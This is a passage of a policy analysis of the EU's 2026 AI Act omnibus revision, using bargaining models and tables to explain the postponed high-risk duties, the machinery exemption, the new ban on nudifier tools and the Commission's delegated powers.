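The supply-chain directive failed four weeks later under the same presidency and voting rule. The main difference was that the FDP dropped its opposition to the AI Act but not to the directive. The take-it-or-leave-it choice helped the AI Act because most governments preferred the deal to no law. It would not have worked if Germany had preferred no law.

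### Whether package deals make fragile laws

A package deal may become fragile once lawmakers change part of it. If Parliament accepted the police exceptions in return for binding rules on models, a later amendment loosening those rules would leave the exceptions in place but weaken what Parliament got in return. Its members would then have good reason to reopen the police chapter, and other groups would make their own demands. EPRS warned in 2026 that the AI omnibus could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original trilogues. Critics of the EU's first omnibus, which cut back the supply-chain directive, made a similar complaint. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Omnibus provisional agreement*, one critic accuses Commission President Ursula von der Leyen of having "opened pandora's box".

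Vague wording is another weakness. Trilogue participants said in interviews that they often used ambiguity on purpose, adding "where appropriate" to satisfy one government and "if necessary" to satisfy another. Towards the end of long talks, they sometimes accepted unclear sentences just to close the file. The disagreement then passes to whoever has to apply the law. For the AI Act, the Commission still had to write about 20 pieces of secondary legislation, which Bertuzzi noted gave governments another chance to influence the rules. France supported the Act on the understanding that it could reargue parts of the models chapter during implementation.

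The opposite argument is that lawmakers leave a package alone because they fear losing their own share of it. In the example above, the Council would gain 3 points by winning back the models chapter, but Parliament might demand the police chapter in return, which is worth 7 points to the Council. If the Council thinks it has a 50% chance of losing the police chapter, it can expect to lose half a point by reopening the law and should leave it alone. If it puts the chance at 25%, it can expect to gain 1.25 points and should reopen the law.

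The Commission can reduce the risk by proposing changes to only one chapter, though Parliament and the Council may add to the proposal, as they did with the ban on nudifier tools. The risk also falls when the groups that would have defended the other half of the bargain lose their majority. Critics say this happened with the supply-chain directive, because the centre-right European People's Party could pass the cuts with far-right votes. Parliament approved the cuts by 428 votes to 218.

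The AI omnibus suggests that positions can reverse. In 2023 Parliament held out for binding rules on models against governments that wanted lighter ones. In the 2026 trilogues, according to Agence Europe, Parliament wanted to take AI covered by twelve product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach, while the Council agreed to do so only for machinery. Fear of retaliation could hardly have protected the high-risk rules for products, since Parliament, which had once defended them, was now asking for the larger exemption.

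It is harder to know whether fear of unravelling the deal protected the models chapter, because nobody can count the changes that governments considered but did not propose. The Commission had left the chapter's main duties out of its proposal anyway.

The effect of vague wording seems to depend on who fills in the details and when. The models chapter and the high-risk chapter both left many details to be settled after adoption. The code of practice for models was ready in time, but the high-risk standards were late.

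## Deadlines and default outcomes

In early 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August without another vote, even though the standards they relied on were late. Political scientists call the result of a failed negotiation the default outcome, or reversion point. It can differ from the status quo, the policy in force during the talks. No company had any high-risk duties before 2 August, so the negotiators could not preserve the status quo by doing nothing. Without a deal, providers of new systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would have had all of those duties from that day.

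When a rule already applies, the default outcome if lawmakers fail to act is the status quo. If lawmakers had tried to loosen the duties on general-purpose models and failed, those duties would have continued. When a rule has a future start date, the default is that it takes effect, which changes the status quo. This seems to favour the rule's supporters, because opponents must find a majority before that date while supporters only have to wait. Even so, the high-risk duties, which had a future start date, did not start on time.

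### What a deadline does to a negotiation

Suppose Parliament and the Council are choosing between three packages that all postpone the high-risk duties but exempt different numbers of product sectors from the AI Act. The scores show how much each side values each package.

| Package | Value to Parliament | Value to the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 4 | 10 |
| Delay, with one sector exempted | 6 | 7 |
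| Delay, with all sectors exempted | 10 | 2 |

Each side accepts any package that it values more than no deal. If the duties are about to start without standards and both sides dread that equally, no deal is worth 0 to each, and all three packages are acceptable. Without a deadline, both sides can leave things as they are and try again next year. If that is worth 5 to each side, Parliament rejects the delay-only package, the Council rejects the package that exempts every sector, and only the middle package is acceptable to both.

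The deadline widens the range of concessions each side might make. To keep the talks from failing, the Council would exempt every sector and Parliament would accept no exemptions at all. Either side may hold out to exploit this, which makes a breakdown more likely even though both want a deal.

The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose, from the packages both sides would accept, the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. If no deal is worth 0 to both, the products are 40, 42 and 20, so they would choose the middle package. The table applies the same rule to other values of no deal.

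| Value of no deal to Parliament | Value of no deal to the Council | Acceptable packages | Package Nash's rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All three | One sector exempted |
| 5 | 5 | One sector exempted | One sector exempted |
| 0 | 5 | Delay only, or one sector exempted | Delay only |
| 5 | 0 | One or all sectors exempted | All sectors exempted |

In this example, a deadline that hurts the Council and Parliament equally leaves the predicted result unchanged. If it hurts one side more, the result moves towards what the other side wants.

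The example treats each institution as one person, but some members of Parliament would have been happy with no deal, because the duties would then have started in August. They could have used this to bargain only if a majority had needed their votes. Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law, so the majority did not need them. A fixed start date protects a rule only if enough of the people whose consent is needed want it to start.

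### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The AI Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate enough for its purpose. Engineers use a standard to set out how to measure that accuracy and what to record. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company that follows the standard meets the duties it covers.

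Companies do not have to use these standards, so the duties could legally have started without them. But each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same system differently. In the preamble to the omnibus, Parliament and the Council argued that the original date would raise costs too much to justify keeping it.

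The Commission asked lawmakers to postpone the duties partly because standards were missing, a gap it had some power to fill. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as standards, when the standards bodies fail to deliver. These were missing too. Writing them would have taken time and expert staff, but the standards bodies had missed their first deadline in April 2025, sixteen months before the duties were due to apply.

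### Why a conditional start date gave way to fixed ones

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties for listed uses six months after the Commission decided that standards or other support was ready, and the duties for AI in regulated products twelve months after. Without a decision, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

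The condition could therefore only make the duties start earlier than those dates. If the Commission had declared the support ready on 1 February 2027, the duties for listed uses would have started on 1 August, four months before the final date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date.

Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept the final dates. The negotiators' working table, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows identical dates in their mandates. Parliament said it made the change to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays. Companies could now plan for a known date, and nobody could lobby the Commission over whether the standards were good enough, but supporters of the duties gave up the chance of an earlier start.

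A conditional start with no final date would have put the duties at far greater risk. By default, they would never have begun, and anyone who benefited from delays in writing the standards would have had a reason to delay them further.

### The 2026 talks, step by step

The postponement was the least disputed part of the omnibus. The dates below for the final stages come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The date in its title, 8 July, is when it was signed, but Parliament and the Council had both approved the text in June.

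| Date in 2026 | Step | Days left before 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Governments' ambassadors adopt the Council's mandate | 142 |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its mandate | 129 |
| 28 April | Second trilogue begins, and fails overnight | 96 |
| 7 May | Third trilogue ends in a deal | 87 |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the agreed text | 47 |
| 29 June | The Council approves it | 34 |
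| 8 July | The presidents of both institutions sign it | 25 |
| 24 July | The Official Journal publishes it | 9 |
| 27 July | It enters into force | 6 |

The dispute was over AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Parliament wanted to remove all twelve groups of products from the Act's direct reach and have the Commission add AI requirements to the product laws later. Most governments disagreed, but Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported the idea. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Merz told German company heads in April he would try to free industrial AI from the Act where possible.

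On 23 April the governments still rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Five days later, the negotiators gave up after 12 hours in the last scheduled trilogue. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that they disagreed about industrial AI and the details of the ban on "nudifier" apps, and Parliament accused the Council of refusing to compromise. Both sides had already agreed on the new dates for the high-risk duties, but neither would pass them without settling the rest.

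IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus*, a commentary on the failure, raised the question of whether companies should stop planning for an extension and treat the August start date as real. This suggests that some had counted on the delay before lawmakers had adopted it. A start date puts less pressure on companies to prepare when they expect lawmakers to move it. Unprepared companies can then point to the cost of complying at short notice, which makes lawmakers more likely to move the date.

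The next session lasted nine hours and ended at about 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that Merz had lobbied other governments and the Commission directly, and that Germany had won over France and Italy. The Council conceded only on machinery. Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party, complained that the Council had accepted just one of twelve transfers, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

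### Did the deadline shape the deal?

The outcome matches the middle package in the example, and the Council retreated within two weeks of refusing, as one would expect with time running out. Parliament also dropped eleven of its twelve demands. But the middle package was the predicted result with or without a deadline, so the content of the deal is weak evidence that the deadline mattered.

Another possible explanation is that Germany changed the minds of the French and Italian governments, so the Council came to value an exemption for machinery more, regardless of the date. The two explanations are hard to separate because the approaching date may have prompted the lobbying.

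The deadline explains the speed better. The omnibus entered into force 81 days after the deal, so at that pace a deal after 13 May would have come too late. EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, which would have been 13 August, after the deadline, so Parliament and the Council made this one effective after three days, citing urgency.

The August start date helps explain the final vote. Parliament's press release gives the result as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since the mandate vote, but opposition had risen by only 12. Many members seem to have disliked the compromise without wanting the duties to start in August.

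The negotiators may still have overestimated the danger. The duties would mainly have affected new systems because of the exemption for those already on the market, and in some countries nobody would have been ready to inspect the new ones. Reaching no deal was probably worth more than 0 to both sides.

Lawmakers could also have avoided the standoff by passing the new dates as a separate law. The EU did this in April 2025 with its rules on supply chains and sustainability reporting, postponing some of them in a short directive and settling their content later. The Commission kept the AI changes separate from its wider digital reform, which Addleshaw Goddard (2026) attributes to the August deadline, but it put the new dates in the same proposal as the other changes to the Act. Members of Parliament who wanted exemptions had good reason to keep the dates and the other changes together, because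 the Council would have had little need to make concessions once the dates had moved.

Caroli argues that the left in Parliament also acted on political calculation, using its influence to push for the nudifier ban and relying on the governments and the Commission to block the exemptions. This strategy nearly failed when the governments began to shift their position.

Roccia, in *White smoke on AI Omnibus, but are lessons really learned?*, calls the time pressure in 2026 partly self-inflicted and makes a similar point about the rush to finish the original Act before the 2024 elections. But the default outcomes were opposite. Failure in 2023 would have meant no AI law before the elections, so supporters of regulation were under more pressure to make concessions. In 2026 it would have meant high-risk duties applying without standards, which put the pressure on those who wanted a delay. Roccia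 also wonders whether more time in the first negotiation would have avoided some of the later repairs. If so, a deadline can help a law pass but make it less durable.

### A reform without a deadline

On the same day as the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The changes would, among other things, narrow the definition of personal data and recognise AI training as a "legitimate interest", a ground on which companies may use personal data without consent. If this negotiation fails, the GDPR stays as it is, so the default outcome is the status quo.

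*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, eleven months after the proposal. They had needed less than four months for the AI omnibus. Governments and members of Parliament who prefer the present law lose nothing by waiting and do well without a deal, so they can refuse more packages.

The comparison is imperfect because the data reform covers more laws and has well-organised critics, so it would probably have been slower even with a deadline. Caroli expects it to take longer but thinks it could be more disruptive. Without a deadline, defenders of the GDPR have a safe default, but companies also have more time to press for larger changes.

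### Who must act to keep a rule

Lawmakers can choose the default outcome when they write a law. The main options differ in who must act for the rule to survive.

| Design | What happens if nobody acts | Who must act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | It continues | Opponents must pass a new law |
| Rule with a sunset clause | It ends on a set date | Supporters must pass a new law |
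| Rule with a review clause | It continues, and the Commission must evaluate it | Opponents must pass a new law |
| Rule with a fixed future start | It begins on a set date | Opponents must pass a new law before that date |
| Rule that starts only when a condition is met | It does not begin | Supporters must get the condition met |

A sunset clause reverses the advantage that veto players give to an existing rule. Four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can normally stop a rule from being loosened. If the rule has an end date, the same four can stop its renewal. The Commission could also let the rule expire by not proposing a renewal, which makes its gatekeeping power much stronger.

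The effect of a sunset clause on strictness depends on who writes the renewal. One example is a seven-member body whose members want an AI rule with strictness 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, where five must agree and the existing rule is at 60. If the rule is permanent, a lenient proposer can bring it down almost to 40. If it is about to expire, leaving a strictness of 0, all seven members would accept a rule at 10 over no rule, so a proposer who wants 10 can get it, 50 points below the existing rule. A strict proposer can keep the expiring rule just below 60, because the member at 30, whose vote is the fifth needed, prefers anything between 0 and 60 to no rule.

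### Whether lawmakers renew temporary laws

Legislatures have renewed some well-known temporary laws and let others lapse. The EU's rules on mobile phone roaming expired in June 2022, and lawmakers replaced them with new ones that run until 2032. The US Congress passed large tax cuts in 2001 that were due to end after 2010, extended them for two years, and then made most of them permanent. But in 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004. It renewed temporary surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act several times before some of them lapsed in 2020.

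Millions of travellers and taxpayers would have noticed at once if the roaming rules or the tax cuts had ended. The benefits of the weapons ban were harder for any one person to see, and its opponents were well organised. AI safety duties look more like the weapons ban, since few people would notice the end of a duty to test a model. Four cases cannot establish a pattern, however, and counting renewals can mislead because lawmakers often accept an end date when they lack the votes for a permanent law. Many temporary laws are therefore politically weak from the start.

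An end date may still be worth accepting if the alternative is no rule. It could also suit a rule that will go out of date quickly, such as a fixed threshold for the most capable models, if supporters are confident they can renew it.

### Reviews and automatic renewal in the AI Act

The AI Act has no general sunset clause. Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the need for wider changes by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat each report every four years. The Act's duties continue whatever the Commission concludes.

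A review can still lead to reopening, because it gives the Commission an occasion to propose amendments, which may tighten or loosen the Act. Lawmakers cited the annual review in the omnibus preamble when they explained the new ban on sexual deepfakes. The Commission can also reopen the Act without waiting for a scheduled review, as it did in 2025, years before the first full report.

The omnibus left Article 112 unchanged, so the Commission's evaluation report is still due in August 2028. Under the old timetable, the duties for listed uses would have applied for two years by then. They will now have applied for eight months, and the duties for AI in products will start on the day the report is due. Lawmakers who want to loosen the high-risk rules could then cite an evaluation based on very little evidence.

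By contrast, the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the Act lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The power covers updates to the list of high-risk uses and to the threshold for the most capable models, so either institution alone could stop those updates without changing the duties themselves. This is safer for the rules than a sunset clause, although the threshold could become outdated if the updates stopped.

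### The next deadline

The high-risk duties for listed uses are now due to apply on 2 December 2027, and they will again take effect by default if lawmakers do nothing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sides with those who think the rules too demanding and argues that the EU only bought itself more time with the omnibus. Critics on the opposite side worry that lawmakers have shown they will move a date when the standards are late.

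This time, the first standard came out more than a year before the duties start, in October 2026, and according to the preamble to the omnibus, the Commission should have the remaining support ready in time. But a preamble does not bind the Commission as an article would, and one standard does not cover all the duties. The first postponement took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a second one by late March 2027 for it to take effect before the duties start.

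## Which provisions survived the 2026 revision of the EU AI Act

The Commission, the Council presidency and the voting rules were the same for every provision of the AI omnibus, so they can't explain why the results differed, for example why machinery makers got an exemption and toy makers did not. They may help explain why the EU revised the Act so quickly.

Only factors that varied between provisions can explain why some fared better than others. A rule may have fared better because it already applied, because companies had the tools to comply with it, or because an EU body gained from it. It may have fared worse because an industry had a government's support, or because the Commission had proposed to change it. Public anger about sexual deepfakes may also have affected the outcome.

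### Ten provisions, from the 2024 text to the final law

*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) summarises where the three institutions stood in March 2026. The day after the deal, the European Parliament and Council of the EU drew up the negotiators' working table, which shows much of the institutions' wording side by side. The last column follows the regulation as adopted.

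| Provision | 2024 text | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | Start on 2 August 2026 | Start six months after it declares support ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 | Start on 2 December 2027 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, products | Start on 2 August 2027 | Start twelve months after it declares support ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 | Start on 2 August 2028 | Start on 2 August 2028 |
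| Machinery | Act applies directly, as for eleven other product laws | No change | No change | Move all twelve product laws out | Only machinery moves out; Commission must add matching rules to machinery law |
| Registration of listed-use systems that providers judge not high-risk | Required | Abolish | Keep a simpler version | Keep a simpler version | Required, with two fewer items to enter |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | Only providers of high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | All providers and users, where necessary | All, where strictly necessary | All; strict test only for providers of high-risk systems | All, where strictly necessary |
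| AI literacy | Companies must act to ensure a sufficient level | Governments and Commission encourage companies | Same as the Commission | Companies must support improvement, with no set level | Companies must support development, with no set level |
| Marking AI-generated content | Start on 2 August 2026 | Older systems get until 2 February 2027 | Same as the Commission | Older systems get until 2 November 2026 | Older systems get until 2 December 2026 |
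| "Nudifier" tools | No specific ban | No ban | Ban, including child sexual abuse material, from 2 February 2027 | Ban on sexual images made without consent | Ban on both, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Supervises systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model | Sole supervisor of these, and of AI in the largest platforms and search engines | Leave some areas to national authorities | No change among those Niestadt lists | Sole supervisor of both groups, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure, policing and finance |
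| Duties of general-purpose model providers | In force since August 2025 | No change | No change | No change to the main duties | No change to the main duties |

Parliament and the Council moved four of the Commission's seven changes back towards the 2024 text. They kept the registration duty, the strict test for sensitive data and an AI literacy duty on companies, and they shortened the proposed extra time for marking AI-generated content. On the high-risk dates, they moved slightly further from the 2024 text by removing a condition that could only have made the duties start earlier.

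The revision takes its literacy duty from Parliament's version and its rule on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, from the Council's. Under that rule, companies may use such data to look for discrimination only if other data would not work, and they must delete it afterwards. The deadline for marking content is one month later than Parliament wanted and two months earlier than the Council wanted.

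Lawmakers also made several less visible changes, including one to which AI systems count as "safety components" of regulated products and can therefore be high-risk. The omnibus excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. Parliament had asked for a narrower definition, which the Commission's proposal did not include.

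Member states also got more time to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing AI before it goes on sale. Each state had to have one by August 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, asked for an extension to December 2027 and got one to August 2027. Neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's mandate had included a new date.

None of the three positions included the clause on limiting high-risk requirements where product law protects people equally well. Negotiators added it during the dispute over regulated products, probably as partial compensation for keeping the eleven product laws under the Act.

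### The ban on nudifier tools

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The Commission had published its proposal to revise the AI Act six weeks earlier. Spain then proposed a ban on the practice in the Council, and by the end of March both the Council and Parliament had included one in their negotiating mandates.

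The Council's ban covered systems "capable of" producing sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider had effective safeguards. Parliament's amendment covered only the images of identifiable people, and also exempted companies with effective safety measures.

The final ban prohibits companies from offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also prohibits them from offering a general system that, without significant technical modification, foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. People and organisations that use a system under their own authority break the rule only if they use it to make such material. The general-system rule matters most for chatbots like Grok, because a ban limited to purpose-built undressing apps would not have covered them.

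"Reasonable and adequate" appears weaker than "effective", the word in both mandates, though the preamble narrows the gap somewhat. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. Examples include filters, refusal training and abuse detection. A company could therefore comply even if some users still bypassed its safeguards, but it would have to correct the misuse it observed or learned about.

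The ban does not cover cartoonish images or clothing try-on tools that expose no intimate parts. Developers may still build the technical capability. Police may handle child abuse material in investigations, and evaluators may handle it to test whether a system complies.

The AI Office will enforce the ban against a tool like Grok, because the omnibus makes it the sole supervisor of AI built into the largest online platforms, including X. The Commission had proposed that power before the scandal, so public anger can't explain the proposal, though it may have made the power harder to oppose. The omnibus also lets the Office inspect company premises, make companies' promises binding and impose daily penalties.

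### Why machinery left the Act's direct reach

The AI Act divides product laws into two groups. The high-risk duties apply directly to the first group, which includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to the second group, which includes civil aviation, and lawmakers or the Commission have to write AI requirements into those laws. The omnibus moved machinery from the first group to the second.

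The Commission must now use delegated acts to add the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems to the EU's machinery regulation, along with the Act's duties on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new rules must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties for other products begin.

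If the EU does nothing more, the duties for AI in toys and lifts will start in August 2028. For AI in machinery, the matching duties will start only if the Commission has adopted its delegated act and neither Parliament nor the Council has objected. The Commission is legally required to act, but late official guidance was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, leaving no record of why. They call the period until August 2028 a two-year limbo, but makers of AI products other than machinery have no high-risk duties until then either. If the Commission does its job, the forklift's maker will also have to ensure the system keeps logs.

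The loss of employers' duties is more lasting. Under the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell workers about it before introducing it. These duties no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine, and the Commission does not have to carry them over. EU workplace safety laws still protect forklift drivers, but they were not written with AI in mind.

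The official reason for moving the 2023 machinery regulation was that it might overlap with the AI Act. Lawmakers did not accept the same argument for moving the other eleven laws. German influence seems to explain the difference. Machine building is one of Germany's largest industries, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had lobbied other governments before the Council gave way.

Germany also had Parliament on its side, unlike in the 2023 dispute over general-purpose models. Parliament already wanted a bigger exemption than the one Germany obtained, so Germany had to persuade only the Council. A government may therefore help an industry most when Parliament already supports the industry's position.

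Parliament's plan was in one respect more protective than it looked, because for medical devices, gas appliances and at least some of the other products, it would have automatically treated the Act's technical requirements as part of the product law. It would also have barred the Commission from going beyond those requirements. The machinery exemption includes neither the automatic transfer nor the bar.

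### Which explanations fit

The table below compares the result for each provision with three of the possible explanations. "Not needed" means that companies could comply without standards or a code.

| Provision | Result | Did it already apply? | Were compliance tools ready? | Did the Commission propose a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | Postponed by 16 months | No | No | Yes |
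| High-risk duties, products | Postponed by 12 months | No | No | Yes |
| Machinery | Moved out | No | No | No |
| Registration | Kept, slightly simpler | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Sensitive data | Permission widened | No | Not needed | Yes |
| AI literacy | Softened | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Marking content | Four extra months for older systems | No | Only by summer 2026 | Yes |
| Nudifier ban | Added | New rule | Not needed | No |
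| AI Office's powers | Widened | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Model providers' duties | Kept | Yes | Yes | No |

Duties with fewer compliance tools available were delayed longer. Model providers had a code of practice and got no delay. Guidelines and a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content appeared around the time the marking duty began, and providers of older systems got four extra months. High-risk systems had no standards, and lawmakers postponed those duties by a year or more. But missing tools can't explain the machinery exemption, since a delay would have allowed time to produce them, and they are irrelevant to half of the provisions.

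Whether a rule had already taken effect may also explain whether it survived. Companies that have paid to comply have less to gain from a change, and lawmakers can't postpone a duty that has already started. The eight original prohibitions and the main duties on models kept their wording, which fits this explanation. But lawmakers softened the literacy duty after it had taken effect and kept the registration duty, which had not yet applied.

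If registration counts as a survivor, this explanation correctly predicts the outcome for seven of the nine older provisions, missing literacy and registration. The Commission's choice of what to reopen does about as well, predicting seven of ten and missing registration, machinery and the nudifier ban. Among the older provisions, the two explanations disagree only about literacy, which the Commission's choice gets right, and machinery, which the first explanation gets right. One case each way can't settle which factor matters more.

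The Commission's choice may also be partly a result of the other conditions. It had less reason to reopen duties that were working, had a code behind them and were under its own supervision. If so, leaving the models chapter out of the proposal reflected the protection it already had more than it added to it. The literacy duty is the best evidence that the Commission's choice mattered in its own right. That duty did not depend on the late standards, yet once it was in the proposal, the Council was ready to relieve companies of it altogether.

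Lobbying through a government closely fits what happened to machinery, but by itself it explains little else in the revision. Eleven product laws stayed under the Act, although Parliament's majority and the German chancellor both wanted to remove more industrial AI from it. Business groups had asked for later high-risk dates, but the missing standards would probably have caused a delay anyway. Spain's role in the nudifier ban shows that a government can also sponsor a stricter rule.

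Institutional self-interest explains how powers were divided better than it explains what companies must do. The Commission proposed more authority for its own AI Office, the Council kept part of that work for national authorities, and governments extended their own deadline for setting up regulatory sandboxes. The Commission is also the only supervisor of general-purpose models, so weaker duties for their providers would have reduced its role. However, it proposed to abolish registration, which would have given supervisors less information, and it gained nothing obvious from delaying the high-risk rules.

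Public attention after the Grok images is the best explanation for the new ban, because the Commission's proposal did not contain one and no existing deadline required it. How much that attention affected the rest of the omnibus is harder to judge. The Council had wanted both the ban and the marking duty for older systems to start on 2 February 2027, and negotiators moved both up to 2 December 2026. They may have seen the two as a single answer to deepfakes, but Parliament's earlier date for marking would have pulled that deadline forward anyway.

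The 2026 revision is least informative about the rules that matter most for advanced AI, the duties on general-purpose models. These duties already applied, had a code of practice and were under the supervision of the Commission, which left them out of its proposal. Any of these factors could have protected them. Neither the Parliament nor the Council tried to loosen them in its negotiating mandate, so there is no failed attempt that might show which factor mattered.

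Parliament's mandate would have added a duty for model providers to share documentation, known limitations and technical access with companies that build their models into high-risk systems. The final law drops that wording but adds "AI model" to the list of items whose suppliers must agree in writing what help they will give the maker of a high-risk system. It also adds fines for breaking this rule. The simplification law therefore slightly increased the obligations of companies that make general-purpose models.

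### Core preserved or protection weakened?

The European Parliament said that the omnibus supports companies while maintaining "the law's main provisions and risk-based approach". The text provides considerable evidence for this view. The omnibus changed the wording of 36 of the Act's 113 articles and added six new ones. It changed two of the eight articles that set the requirements for high-risk systems, one on data and one on technical documentation. The risk categories and the original prohibitions remain.

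Counting articles overstates how much of the Act survived, though, because Article 113 alone contains the start dates. Moving those dates also enlarged the group of older systems exempt from the high-risk duties. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* ("EU Parliament and Council agree on looser duties for industry"), described the deal as weakening certain rules for industry and delaying them considerably. Ståhl and Romani also see weaker protection for workers. They warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported brakes, which still qualify under the present definition if they exist to prevent collisions.

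Critics on the other side think lawmakers changed too little. Raposo, for instance, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports the same split over the EU's wider deregulation drive, which industry finds too slow and digital-rights groups think goes too far. Industry is comparing the result with what it asked for, and digital-rights groups with what the EU had already promised, so complaints from both sides don't show that lawmakers found the right balance.

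Compared with the 2024 text, the revised Act gives weaker protection to people whom AI systems assess for a job or a loan before December 2027, workers who use AI-equipped machines, and staff whose employers no longer have to ensure that they understand AI. It gives stronger protection to people whose photographs others might turn into sexual images. The public's protection from the most capable models has changed very little.

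It is fair to say that the omnibus preserved the core of the Act's text, but it is too early to say the same of the high-risk rules, which do not yet bind anyone. Their core will have been preserved if the duties for listed uses start in December 2027 and the Commission has the machinery rules in place by August 2028. If either is delayed, the omnibus will look more like the first step in dismantling the high-risk rules.

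## Rules made outside the legislature

The AI omnibus barely changed the duties on providers of general-purpose models, but the Act does not settle which safety tests are good enough or how much risk is too much, and the European Commission can change which models count. The Commission, the standards bodies and the companies fill these gaps, usually without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public explanation of the Act, presents this as a strength because standards and codes can adapt to new technical solutions.

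The table compares these measures with an ordinary EU law, and adds two kinds of rule that have almost no veto players.

| Measure | Who changes it | What it takes to stop a change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | A blocking minority of governments, or a majority in Parliament | About seven months for the omnibus |
| Delegated act | Commission | 361 members of Parliament, or 20 governments representing 65% of the population | Three to six months after adoption |
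| Implementing act | Commission | Usually a qualified majority of governments against it in a committee | No fixed objection period |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, then the Commission | A lost vote among national standards bodies, or the Commission's refusal to recognise it | Over three years for the first |
| Code of Practice | Experts working with the AI Office | The Commission's refusal to endorse it, or companies' refusal to sign | About ten months for the first |
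| Commission guidelines | Commission | A court ruling | No fixed time |
| US executive order | President | A court ruling or an Act of Congress | A day |
| Company safety framework | The company's leadership | Whatever the company's own rules require | A day |

### Delegated acts

Delegated acts can change much of what the AI Act requires. According to the preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER XI*, they can amend the list of high-risk uses, the conditions under which a listed system is not considered high-risk, the required contents of technical documentation and the threshold for the most capable models.

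The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, who have no vote, then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. Each has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner.

Parliament can object to a delegated act by a majority of all its members. The Council needs 20 governments to object, because a higher threshold applies when it is not voting on a Commission proposal. Thirteen governments can block a law by withholding their support, but they cannot stop a delegated act.

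Suppose seven governments want an AI rule with strictness 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the rule stands at 60. If a change needs five votes, the rule stays at 60. If the Commission can act alone unless five governments object, it can move the rule anywhere above 40 and below 80. At 41, only the four strictest governments prefer the old rule, and at 79 only the four most lenient do. After a cut to 41, five governments would want a stricter rule again, but they could not pass a law to restore it unless the Commission proposed one.

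Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Revocation would prevent further changes but would not cancel delegated acts already in force. Most of these powers next come up for renewal in 2029, and either institution can end them if it opposes renewal by about the start of May.

### The computing threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

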